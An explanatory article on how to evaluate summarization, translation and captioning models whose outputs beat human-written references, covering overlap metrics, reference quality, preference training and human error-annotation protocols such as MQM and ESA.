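# Judging models that outperform the human-written references they were trained on

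## What human-written references are for, and how a model can exceed them

Programs for summarization, machine translation and image captioning take a *source*, such as an article, a German page or a photograph, and write an *output*, such as a summary, an English translation or a caption. For decades, researchers have built and graded these programs using a *reference*, a text that a person wrote for the same source. This practice assumes that the person's text is better, and researchers had little reason to question this while the programs wrote badly. Some programs now write texts that judges prefer to the human ones. For these programs, similarity to the reference no longer measures quality, and researchers disagree about what should replace it.

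*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes an example with a source text, a human-written reference and a model's output. The source is a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old man who is nervous about his first ever date and would like tips. He had a girlfriend for three years, but he explains that no actual dating happened. Tomorrow he will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. The reference is the poster's own summary: "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", followed by a question about what to bring and do. One of the models wrote "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", and asked for tips. Someone who read only the reference would probably picture a man just out of a long relationship, which is wrong. The model's output avoids this error by leaving out the girlfriend.

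The same researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used references in three ways. First, they trained models to imitate them. Over more than 100,000 posts, they adjusted each model to make every next word of the reference more probable, given the post and the words so far. Second, they checked how well their imitation training worked on news articles by using ROUGE, an automatic score for similarity to the reference. Third, they included references in comparisons where hired labelers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. A side's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons it wins. Translation researchers also evaluate references alongside the output of systems. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, ranks systems by human evaluation, and in the campaigns that Kim, Park and Kim (2026) analyse in *REBEAL*, annotators marked errors in the human reference just as they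 did in each system's translation.

The same set of references can be fine for one of these jobs and useless for another. Training can tolerate many mediocre references, because the model sees so many references overall. A reference used to score an output has to be correct for that particular sentence, and scoring works better if good outputs are worded like it. References used as a human baseline have to represent what a competent person can do, or beating them means little.

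### Scoring by shared wording

A *reference-based metric* is a score that a program computes by comparing an output with one or more references. Such metrics rest on the assumption that the more similar an output is to the reference, the better it is, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*. The oldest metrics still in wide use measure similarity by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

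BLEU, from 2002, was made for translation. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then the share of its two-word runs, three-word runs and four-word runs, and combines the four shares ($p_1$ to $p_4$) in a geometric mean:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

A word counts as matched at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so repeating "the" beyond that doesn't raise the score. The factor $B$ is below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. ROUGE, from 2004, was made for summaries and instead mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

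For example, we might have the French sentence "Le conseil a reporté à mardi le vote sur le nouveau pont" (*mardi* is Tuesday), one human reference, and two outputs.

| | Text | BLEU | ROUGE-L (share of the reference's words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The council postponed the vote on the new bridge until Tuesday. | | |
| Output A | Councillors have pushed the vote on the new bridge back to Tuesday. | 0.43 | 0.64 |
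| Output B | The council postponed the vote on the new bridge until Thursday. | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Output A is a good translation. It shares 7 of its 12 words with the reference, 5 of its 11 two-word runs, 4 of its 10 three-word runs and 3 of its 9 four-word runs. Its BLEU score is the fourth root of the product of these fractions, which is 0.43. Output B gives the wrong day for the meeting but scores 0.89, because it matches 10 of 11 words and 9 of 10, 8 of 9 and 7 of 8 of the longer runs. (BLEU is meant for whole test sets, where individual accidents like this partly average out, but the arithmetic is the same.) Either metric treats a wrong weekday as one unmatched word and penalizes it no more than a synonym.

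A copy of the reference gets the top score. This is harmless as long as the reference is the best text available. But suppose the human translator had been the one to write "Thursday" by mistake. Output B would then be a perfect copy and score 1.00, while an output that corrected the day and kept every other word would score 0.89, the same penalty the mistake received before.

Human-written references often contain errors. Across nine WMT test sets from 2022 to 2024, Kim and colleagues found that annotators had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the set. Many of those errors are minor matters of style, and the annotators, guidelines and text types differed from year to year, so the range reflects differences in marking as much as differences in the translators' work.

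The wording problem arises even when the reference is sound. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase German reference translations as heavily as they could. In one version of a headline about church bells falling silent as Harlem's churches struggle, the churches' problems silence the bells. In another, the churches are fighting problems, so the bells no longer ring. Both are fair renderings, but they share little wording. Freitag and colleagues were more worried that the mismatch favours one style of translation. Human translators tend to stay close to the word order and vocabulary of the source, a style known as *translationese*, so overlap scores favour systems that also write translationese and mark down those that write more natural German. In both 2018 and 2019, the English–German system with the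 best automatic score at WMT was not the one human raters ranked first.

People accepted this limit mostly because comparison with a reference worked well enough on bad systems. A garbled output differs from the reference mainly in ways that it would differ from any good text. Oliva and colleagues cite earlier research in which word-overlap metrics picked out the poor systems but struggled to tell medium quality from high. Newer metrics compare numerical representations of meaning, which helps with paraphrase, though the survey notes that they can place a sentence and its negation close together. These metrics still have a ceiling when they measure only similarity, because no output can be more similar to the reference than the reference itself.

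### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

The natural view, which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) state in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a paper on training translation models, is that training a model to reproduce references caps it at the quality of those references.

There is a proof of something close to this. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ writers who contribute equally to the training data, and a model that learns the data perfectly. For a given source, the model's probabilities are then simply the average of the writers' probabilities. Write $R(f_i)$ for the average quality of writer $i$ and $R(\bar f)$ for that of the model. If the model writes by drawing at random from what it has learned, then

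$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

So the perfect imitator is exactly as good as the average writer, and can never beat the best one.

A model can make fewer errors than its references if it chooses its most probable output instead of sampling at random. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly they favour their most probable continuation. At temperature 1 they sample in proportion to the learned probabilities; near 0 they nearly always take the most probable option. Suppose ten translators each get one detail in ten wrong, but not the same detail. For a given detail, such as a weekday, nine correctly write "Tuesday" and one writes something else. A model trained on their translations will be wrong as often as they are if it samples, but right nearly every time if it takes the most probable word, because that is in effect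 a majority vote.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained small models on the moves of human games from Lichess, using only players below a rating limit. At temperature 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. At ordinary temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the proof implies. Most of the gain came from a small set of positions, presumably the ones where players blunder. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating, which the researchers link to a lack of variety in its data.

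*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, in which a hundred simulated experts wrote about a world of fictional facts. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and had random errors in place of the rest. After fine-tuning on their writings, the language model GPT-2 gave the right answer for more than 80% of the facts at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. The experts' wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, so the right answer was usually the most common one even though only about a fifth of the experts gave it. At temperature 1, where the model samples from its probabilities, its accuracy fell to roughly that of the experts.

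All of this depends on errors being independent, and many errors in real text are not. Typing slips, misread dates and skipped clauses should mostly cancel, but habits that most writers share will not. If nearly every translator leans toward the word order of the source, the vote will favor translationese. The Reddit models also suggest how far voting goes on its own. Stiennon and colleagues used temperature 0 for every model in their final evaluations, and a large model trained only to imitate the references won just 43% of comparisons against those references.

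Evaluation against references, however, sets a lower bar than the definition used by Zhang and colleagues, which requires a model to beat the best of its teachers. The model is usually compared with whoever happened to write the reference for that source, however well they were working that day. A model that reliably writes what a typical translator writes when paying attention could win well over half the time without matching the best translator in the pool.

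### Knowledge the writer did not have

References are also only a small part of what a modern model learns from. Before it sees any, it goes through *pretraining*, where it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It may have seen hundreds of mentions of a drug name or a minor Haitian government body that is unfamiliar to a human translator, who would have to look it up or guess.

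Abreu and colleagues describe two ways this kind of breadth can help. In one, the model learns each subject from the people who know it. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so they have more influence on the model's answers to legal questions. In their simulation, this let the model reach high accuracy even where each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. In the other, the model combines facts that no single expert knew together. It learns one link in a chain from one source and the next from another, and answers a question that needs both.

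These experiments used a small model and made-up facts, so they show that the routes exist but not how much they contribute to any real translation system's lead. Names are a plausible place to look for their effect. In the three WMT test sets whose annotation has a category for names, errors in names made up between 2.6% and 14.7% of all the errors that Kim and colleagues found in the references. A model's wide reading ought to help with names. It should help much less with summarizing a Reddit post, because the poster knows the situation better than any model could, and if the poster's summary fails, it is because they forget what strangers don't know.

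### Training on what judges prefer

Changing the training goal moves a model furthest from the references. Stiennon and colleagues give several reasons why imitation falls short of what people want from a summary. Imitation training doesn't distinguish important errors from minor ones, so it treats an invented fact and an unexpected synonym alike. It also pushes the model to give some probability to every reference, including the bad ones. Finally, a model trained only to continue human text can make mistakes when it has to continue its own.

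Their alternative has three steps. Labelers compare pairs of summaries of the same post, some by models and some by the original posters. The researchers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to give a number $r(x,y)$ to a summary $y$ of a post $x$, such that the preferred summary of each pair gets the higher number. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

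where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the difference between two rewards becomes a probability of being preferred. Finally they adjust the summarizing model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation model it started as.

In that loss, the reference is one more candidate that can lose, not the correct answer. OpenAI's researchers shifted the reward scale so that the references averaged 0, and a model can score above that. A model trained this way won 61% of its comparisons with the references, though it was a tenth the size of the imitator that won 43%.

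Xu and colleagues did something similar for translation, using automatic metrics in place of labelers. For each source sentence, they took the reference, a translation by GPT-4 and one by their own earlier model, and scored all three with two metrics that do not use a reference. They then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring version and avoid the lowest, even when the lowest was the human text. On one of the metrics, GPT-4 scored above the reference for 79% of sentences when translating into English, but only 49% when translating out of it. The 79% figure probably overstates the case against human translators, because the sentences come from FLORES, a collection of English text translated into other languages. The English "references" are therefore the original sentences, and they were marked down for departing from translations of themselves.

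A common explanation for why comparing texts teaches a model more than showing it good ones is that recognising a better text is easier than writing one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on the Reddit task in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They trained models on the same human preferences in two ways: directly, or by first fitting a reward model and then using it to rank new summaries for further training. The reward model adds no information about what people like, and they prove that both methods should give the same result under idealised assumptions. In practice, using the reward model raised the win rate by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points over direct training, as judged by GPT-4o.

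Their explanation is that judging summaries is simpler to learn than writing them, and they offer some evidence. A reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. They also predicted where the advantage should vanish. With two-word summaries, which are hardly harder to write than to judge, training through a reward model gained about one point at most. It gained nothing when ROUGE-L replaced the preferences, because judging a summary by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and a model that knows the reference can just write it down.

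*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives an example from outside language, in which models learned to check whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to the start, but could not find such routes. The paper also disputes part of the explanation above. Swamy and colleagues think that a model which judges texts by its own word probabilities has to learn, in effect, to write them, but this paper proves that it does not. The disagreement matters for choosing a training method, but both papers accept that a model can be able to judge something without being able to produce it.

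When a model beats its references because random slips have cancelled out, or because it knows a name the translator got wrong, its text is better by almost any standard. This is less certain when the model wins after training on preferences, because that training makes it better at pleasing judges. If the judges like long summaries or a confident tone, the model will have learned to produce those too.

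### What to measure against instead

A *super-reference result* is one in which judges rate model outputs above the human references, and all three tasks now have one. OpenAI's labelers preferred model summaries of Reddit posts to the human references, and WMT's annotators scored the best system above the reference in all three language pairs that Kim and colleagues examined for 2024. Raters have also preferred model-written image captions, though well after models had overtaken humans on CIDEr, an automatic score. It is less clear how solid these results are. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists re-rated English–Russian translations without time pressure. Two systems had lower error scores than the human reference, but the reference scored very slightly higher on overall quality.

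Researchers have proposed four ways to evaluate a model whose outputs can be better than the references. The first is to keep references but improve them, with stronger writers, more careful checking or several versions of each text. The second is to drop the references and have people judge every output directly against the source. The third is a cheaper variant of the second that replaces the people with *reference-free metrics*, which compute a score from the source and the output alone, or *model judges*, which are language models prompted to score or compare outputs. Fourth, researchers who distrust overall verdicts, whether human or automatic, would base the evaluation on properties that someone can check, such as whether the day in the translation matches the day in the source.

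## The view that the references should be made better

When a model outperforms its references, researchers who want to keep references reply that the references were probably bad. Agencies translate test sets under deadlines and limited budgets, and many reference summaries are highlights that researchers copied from news sites. These researchers would hire better writers, brief them properly and check their work, as some researchers did when they commissioned summaries from freelance writers. They could then continue to compare models with references.

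In *Beyond Human-Only*, for example, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) had experts rate Chinese–English translations of the 2023 WMT test sets using MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). Raters mark each error with a type and a severity, and the weighted errors add up to a score, so lower is better. A new professional translation that the researchers ordered scored 2.05 per sentence, slightly better than the top-ranked system's 2.22. WMT's official human reference scored 5.63, worse than even a middling system's 3.98, so comparing the systems with that reference alone would have made machines seem far better than human translators.

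For English–German, however, a new professional translation was worse than the official reference. It scored 3.79 per paragraph, against 2.80 for the reference and 3.30 for GPT-4 (lower is better). So ordering another translation doesn't reliably improve the references, and several groups have looked for methods that do.

### Translations by people who take their time

The most thorough method produces an "optimal reference translation", a term from *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues, 2023). WMT's organizers had paid an agency for three separate Czech translations of 130 English news articles. Two translators who are also translation scholars planned to combine the best parts of these, but the agency's work was often too poor, so they mostly wrote their own. One drafted a translation. The other compared it with the English and commented on individual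 segments, and the first accepted each comment or gave reasons for rejecting it. They continued until neither could suggest an improvement.

Eleven native Czech speakers rated the result. Four were professional translators, three were translation students and four had no such training. For each of 20 articles, they saw eight consecutive segments (roughly sentences) in the optimal translation and the three agency versions, side by side and in shuffled order. They graded each segment from 0 to 6 on overall quality and on six narrower categories, such as meaning and style. The optimal translation scored highest in every category, and the three agency versions beat it on overall quality in only 6.2%, 5.0% and 4.0% of cases.

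The researchers examined the cases where it lost and blamed most of them on the raters. In one, a chief medical officer says that a patient needed a second collection of stem cells. One agency version has the patient insisting on the procedure, and another turns the officer into a health ministry director. An untrained rater gave both of them 6 for meaning, and gave 4 to the optimal version, which has neither mistake. (One of the two translators is a co-author, so the researchers were partly marking their own work, but this example seems clear enough.)

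Only skilled readers notice what the extra work achieved. Untrained raters gave an average score of 5.8, and professional translators gave 5.0. Raters' scores also correlated with each other much less for the optimal translation (0.13) than for the worst agency version (0.50), probably because the optimal translation had few errors for them to agree on. Since the raters saw only human translations, the study doesn't show whether a machine could match the optimal one.

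A better translation isn't necessarily a better yardstick. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, used each of the four human versions as the reference for scoring systems from WMT 2020. They took pairs of machine translations of the same sentence and checked whether a metric preferred the same one as human raters, using

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{pairs}}$$

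Averaged over six metrics, $\tau$ was 0.129 and 0.141 with the two weaker agency versions, 0.154 with the best one and 0.147 with the optimal translation.

In one of Zouhar and Bojar's examples, a system's Czech translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" scores 100 BLEU against one good reference and 10 against another, which starts with Europe's elite and puts the students last. Czech uses word order to mark what is new in a sentence, so the two academics often rearranged sentences this way, while the systems of 2020 stayed close to the English. Zouhar and Bojar expect optimal references to work better with more fluent systems.

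The gap between 0.154 and 0.147 is small and comes from a small dataset. The two papers also disagree about which agency version was largely a corrected machine translation. The earlier paper says it was the best version, and the later paper says it was the worst. If it was the best, some of its advantage as a reference may come from wording it shares with the systems' output.

### Rewording the reference

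Freitag and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness with their heavily paraphrased references. Lighter paraphrases, which they tried first, had little effect on the metrics. They had four references for each sentence: the official WMT one, a second professional translation, and a paraphrase of each. Raters scored the accuracy of every reference from 0 to 100, so the researchers could also build sets from the best-rated reference for each sentence.

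They tested each set by comparing BLEU's ranking of 22 WMT systems with the human ranking, and by checking whether BLEU put three further systems in the right order. Two of these had extra training on German text and wrote more natural German, and human raters preferred both to the third.

| Reference set | Accuracy rating | Agreement with human ranking ($\tau$) | Three systems in the right order? |
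|---|---|---|---|
| Official WMT reference | 85.3 | 0.72 | No |
| Paraphrase of it | 81.8 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Better-rated of the two translations | 92.8 | 0.78 | No |
| Best-rated of all four versions | 95.3 | 0.79 | No |

The most accurate set of references ranked the 22 systems no better than a paraphrase that raters scored 13 points lower, and it failed the second test, which the paraphrase passed. The margins in that test are small with the paraphrase (12.5, 12.7 and 12.9 BLEU), but with the official reference, the system that raters liked least scored highest by a point and a half.

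Freitag and colleagues looked at which word sequences the best system shared with each reference. The most common four-part match with the official reference, counting punctuation, was the German for ", he said.", which a system gets by following the English sentence structure. With the paraphrase, the top matches were phrases about the content, such as "7.5 magnitude earthquake". The accuracy ratings may also be slightly unfair to the paraphrases, since a word-for-word translation is easier to check.

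This seems to conflict with the Czech result, where rearranged sentences made worse references. The results probably differ because Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems, while Zouhar and Bojar compared single sentences. Over 2,000 sentences, chance mismatches between a system's wording and an unusually worded reference mostly average out, but the bias towards translationese remains, so removing that bias helps. On a single sentence, one such mismatch can decide the result.

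### Several references for each source

If the wording of a single reference is partly arbitrary, an obvious fix is to collect more references. Whether this works depends on how a metric combines them. BLEU traditionally counts a word sequence as correct if it occurs in any of the references. In Freitag and colleagues' test, using all four versions in this way gave a $\tau$ of 0.75, below the 0.79 of a single paraphrase, because the ordinary translations again allowed easy matches. Zouhar and Bojar instead scored each output against every reference separately and averaged the scores. With all four human versions, this raised $\tau$ to 0.166, higher than with any single one, and gains continued up to about seven references.

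They also asked how to spend a fixed budget, assuming that the optimal translation costs three times as much as the cheapest. When money is short, upgrading some of the references is better than buying a second cheap one for every sentence. With more money, extra references become worth buying.

Summaries vary more than translations, because writers also choose what to include. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of reference affects a ranking of summarization systems. They used three collections with several human summaries per text, including one with eleven summaries for each of 100 news articles. They drew one reference at random for each text, ranked the systems by a metric, and repeated this 100 times. With ROUGE or BLEU, rankings by the same metric agreed only weakly to moderately, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Rankings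 by BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, were more stable. ROUGE needed five to ten references per text to be as stable as BERTScore was with one.

More references also brought the metrics closer to human judgement on that collection, but the systems compared were from 2017 to 2019. On summaries by four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, extra references made no difference or slightly reduced agreement with human judgement. This counts against the approach, which is meant to improve the scoring of good outputs, although the test covered only 48 documents.

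The same 48 documents offer some support for the idea that briefing matters, because their human summaries followed written guidelines and were not far behind the models' summaries, if they were behind at all. Three graduate students rated both. Casola and colleagues report that the models typically scored higher, but of the 16 average scores (four models on four criteria), nine were above the human average, six were below it and one was equal. Only GPT-4o scored higher than the human summaries on consistency with the source.

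### Combining people and machines

Liu and colleagues tested a cheaper way to raise quality, in which one party translates and another corrects. They compared eleven combinations. For English–German, a second professional who edited the new human translation improved its MQM score only from 3.79 to 3.53, while a language model that searched for errors and fixed them brought it to 2.76. A human editor improved GPT-4's translation from 3.30 to 2.98, but the model made it slightly worse. For Chinese–English, both methods that paired a human with a model were again in the top group.

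People and models apparently overlook the kinds of errors they make themselves. Human editors changed 68% of GPT-4's paragraphs but only 35% of the human translator's, though the raters had found more wrong with the human ones. The researchers assume that correcting a text costs 60% as much as translating it. That is therefore the relative cost of a *post-edited translation*, meaning a machine translation that a person has corrected. Having a model revise a human translation adds no human labor.

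Using a post-edited translation as the reference favors the system whose output was edited. GPT-4's English–German output, for example, has a BLEU score of 81 against its own corrected version, so a system that words things differently would be at a disadvantage. WMT tells its reference translators to work from scratch.

### Whether references still help

Improving references is worthwhile only if they are still useful, and *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they are. The organizers compared dozens of automatic scorers with human ratings, and 14 of the language pairs had references. At the segment level, a scorer had to rank different translations of the same passage in the same order as human raters did. At the system level, it had to rank whole systems.

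The top three places at the segment level all went to old metrics that measure similarity to the reference: YiSi-1 (0.558), chrF (0.554) and BERTScore (0.553). ChrF only counts shared runs of characters. The best scorer without a reference reached 0.533, and GPT-4.1, which simply got a prompt asking for a score, reached 0.489. Three scorers have close relatives that work without references, which gives a more direct comparison:

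| Scorer | Segment level, with / without reference | System level, with / without reference |
|---|---|---|
| TASER (a prompted reasoning model) | 0.549 / 0.499 | 0.846 / 0.833 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.539 / 0.524 | 0.727 / 0.681 |
| COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 | 0.539 / 0.484 | 0.709 / 0.526 |

The reference helped every time. But GPT-4.1 tied for first at ranking whole systems, with a score of 0.849 and no reference, so a strong enough judge can do that task without one.

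Lavie and colleagues call the old metrics' success surprising and don't fully explain it. The passages were longer and harder than in earlier years, and some systems wrote in the wrong dialect or script. Developers had also trained some systems to score well on the newer metrics. When the organizers left such systems out, COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while YiSi-1's barely changed.

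Reference quality mattered a great deal for the old metrics. The organizers compared five language pairs where human raters ranked the reference alone in first place with three where it ranked low. System-level agreement with the raters was lower in the second group by 0.163 for YiSi-1 and 0.152 for chrF, both old metrics, but by 0.030 for GPT-4.1. Harder languages can't be the whole explanation, because several reference-free scorers did better in the second group. This is probably the best evidence for investing in references, because the metrics that depend on them most have the most to gain.

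### Allowing an output to beat the reference

Better references don't remove the ceiling on similarity metrics. Noh and colleagues proposed RESUME in 2024 to remove it. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method subtracts a baseline for the reference from an output's score, so an output as good as the reference scores zero and a better one can score above zero.

Subtracting the reference's score from each output's score isn't enough to show which outputs are better than the reference. A pure similarity metric gives the reference full marks when compared with itself, so every other text would end up with a negative score. Subtracting the same baseline from every output for a sentence also leaves their order unchanged. The correction therefore needs an estimate of how well the reference renders the source, which means the reference has to be assessed like any other text.

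Contrastive Preference Optimization, the training method by Xu and colleagues, does something similar for training data, where the reference has to compete with two machine translations. If $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the best- and worst-scoring of the three texts for a source $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a translation, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big) - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

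The first term pushes the model to favor the better text over the worse one, and $\beta$ controls how sharply. The second term is ordinary imitation of the better text, so the model imitates the human reference only for sentences where that reference scores highest. With about 22,000 sentence pairs, this training brought a fairly small model to GPT-4's level or above on automatic metrics. It costs much less than commissioning better translations, but any bias in the metrics used to pick the better text also biases the training data.

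### How long a repair lasts

The main objection is that models will overtake the improved references too. Zouhar and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe their aim as extending the "expiry date" of reference-based evaluation. References can expire quickly. Kim and colleagues found that the human reference ranked first in five of six WMT language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. But this varies by language. In 2025, the reference alone ranked first in five pairs, including translation into Estonian and Icelandic.

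Each further improvement also costs more. Zouhar and colleagues expect a second round of checking to find fewer new errors than the first. In Liu and colleagues' English–German test, two rounds of human editing raised the cost to 2.2 times that of a plain translation but only improved the score from 3.79 to 3.70 (lower is better). Confirming that an expensive reference is better also requires expensive raters, as the Czech ratings showed.

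Machine revision weakens the cost argument, because the models that revise references improve along with the systems they help to test. Where no human reference exists, researchers can select a machine output as a *pseudo-reference*. But comparing a system with such texts no longer shows how it compares with a person, and someone still has to establish that the revised text is better than the outputs it will score. Liu and colleagues did this by having experts judge every version against the source. Experts can judge the systems' outputs directly in the same way. The remaining advantage of a reference is that developers can reuse it for thousands of outputs without hiring the experts again.

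## The view that people should judge every output against the source

Researchers who would drop references altogether argue that a translation should be judged against its source, because its purpose is to convey what the source says. Someone who can't read the French sentence about the council wants to know when the vote is. Similarity to a professional's English is only indirect evidence that a translation gets this right, and a judge who reads both languages can check the source instead. If the professional wrote "Thursday" by mistake, the judge can see that *mardi* means Tuesday and rank a machine that wrote "Tuesday" above the professional.

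On this view, raters should judge human and machine translations against the source by the same rules, without knowing which is which. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) evaluated three human translations of an English–German test set alongside the output of seven systems. They hid all the names and showed the ten versions to each rater in a different random order. A machine translation can then score above a human one, and a sloppy human translation can come last, because no one has decided beforehand which should be better.

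One objection is that the source alone doesn't determine what a good translation is, since a lawyer and a teenager may want different English for the same message. Organizers can deal with this by telling translators and raters what the text is for. WMT (2026) attached instructions to each text, such as a request for formal language or a list of required terms, and said that ignoring them would count as an error. It also planned to have raters judge translations of speech against the original video, because the transcripts given to the systems contained mistakes.

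### When raters see a reference

Raters who judge against the source must know both languages well, which makes them expensive and sometimes hard to find. For translation into English, WMT has at times instead used crowd workers who compared each output with a human reference. Such raters tend to overrate outputs that resemble the reference and mark down correct outputs that differ from it. This tendency is called *reference bias*, and BLEU has the same fault.

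Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, re-examined WMT's 2019 German–English evaluation. WMT had two human translations. It showed raters the first as the reference and had them score the second along with the systems' output, and the best system tied with the second human translation. The two human translations shared little wording, with a BLEU score of 21.9, while the system scored 35.9 against the reference. Toral then had two professional translators rank all three texts with the source in front of them. Both preferred the second human translation to the reference (by 49% to 35% and by 56% to 37%, with the rest tied) and to the system's output. The 2019 raters had therefore probably marked down the best of the three texts because it differed from a weaker reference.

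Besides changing the role of the reference, Toral used new raters and showed them more of the surrounding text. Two of them were translators. A third, who knew German well but wasn't a translator, did the same task and preferred the reference to the human contestant, so some of the 2019 result may come from using untrained raters. Of the earlier experiments that Toral cites, two found reference bias and one did not.

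### Giving a score or making a choice

The simplest protocol for judging an output against its source is *direct assessment*, in which a rater reads both and scores the output from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect. Any competent bilingual can do this quickly. But raters use the scale differently, so organizers need many ratings to average out the noise. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that WMT collected about 1,400 per system in 2023. The score also doesn't show why the rater chose it. A rater who gives the "Thursday" translation 90 may think the day is a small matter, or may not have noticed it.

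Raters who only choose the better of two outputs don't need a shared scale. WMT used rankings of this kind from 2008 to 2016, before it moved to scores. Raters' choices produce a win rate, which depends on how researchers treat ties. Suppose raters prefer the system's translation in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer the human translation in 30, and call 30 tied. The system's win rate is 40% if researchers count only wins, 57% if they drop the ties, and 55% if they count each tie as half a win.

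Paired comparison has no perfect score, because even a 100% win rate shows only that one side always beat the other, and both could be bad. A win also counts the same whether the losing output gets a weekday wrong or has a slightly clumsy phrase. The number of comparisons rises quickly with the number of contestants, and 13 contestants form 78 pairs. Researchers can have raters judge only some of the pairs and use a statistical model to correct for some systems facing stronger opponents. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, object that the strengths such a model estimates are harder to interpret than a plain average score.

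### Counting errors

Freitag, Foster and colleagues argue that any overall judgement already rests on noticing errors, so raters should write the errors down. This is the idea behind MQM. Its error categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (local conventions, such as date formats), and it has three severities. Major errors are real mistakes in translation or grammar, minor errors are imperfections, and neutral ones are matters of taste that cost nothing. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues proposed, a passage scores

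$$5\,n_{\text{major}} + n_{\text{minor}} + 0.1\,n_{\text{punctuation}}$$

where $n_{\text{punctuation}}$ is the number of minor punctuation errors and $n_{\text{minor}}$ the number of all other minor errors. A perfect passage scores 0. The worst score is 25, because raters mark at most five errors per passage, choosing the most severe, and text too garbled to analyse gets a flat 25.

Suppose a system translates the French sentence as "The council postponed the vote for the new bridge until Thursday", with no full stop. An MQM rater could mark it like this:

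| Error | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thursday" for "Tuesday" | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| "vote for" instead of "vote on" | Fluency | Minor | 1 |
| Missing full stop | Fluency (punctuation) | Minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **6.1** |

Output A from the earlier example, "Councillors have pushed the vote on the new bridge back to Tuesday", would score 0, although its BLEU score was less than half that of a translation with the wrong day.

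The researchers chose the weights partly for statistical convenience. They tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and separating the systems. They did not ask readers whether one major error, such as a wrong weekday, is as bad as five minor ones, such as awkward phrases.

MQM is also expensive. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Error Span Annotation* that trained MQM raters can charge twice as much as translators or other bilinguals, and that annotating a passage can cost up to about ten times as much as with direct assessment. Some smaller languages have no trained raters. Adding up penalties also works badly for long passages. If a text contained the bridge sentence twice, with the same errors each time, its penalty would double to 12.2, though the translation would be no worse. But under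 the limit of five errors, a sixth error adds nothing to the penalty.

The same score can mean quite different things in two campaigns, even if both use the same formula and 0 is perfect in both. WMT's MQM raters marked an average of 3.37 errors per passage in a set of English–German translations from 2023. Other experienced MQM raters, hired by Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, marked an average of 0.53 in the same translations.

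### Marking errors, then giving a score

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA), which combines direct assessment with part of MQM. Raters mark each error as minor or major but don't classify it by type, and they use a special tag for anything missing. They then score the passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. The instructions describe 33 as flawed, 66 as good with small issues and 100 as perfect in meaning and style.

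An ESA rater would mark the same three errors in the bridge sentence and might give it 45, but would not calculate that score from the marks. If the sentence were part of a long and otherwise flawless paragraph, the rater might give the whole paragraph 85, while the MQM penalty would still be 6.1. The rater can also recognize when two marks come from a single mistake. In one example from the ESA study, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. This made two separate words wrong, so the rater marked both but gave the sentence 70. MQM's formula would count the mistake twice.

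To test ESA, the researchers had raters judge 12 systems and one human translation from WMT 2023. ESA put about 95% of the 78 pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM ratings, as did a repeat of MQM with new raters. The ESA raters were translators and other bilinguals, not MQM specialists. Their overall scores worked better than scores calculated from their error marks with MQM-style weights, so the overall scores add information that the marks don't capture.

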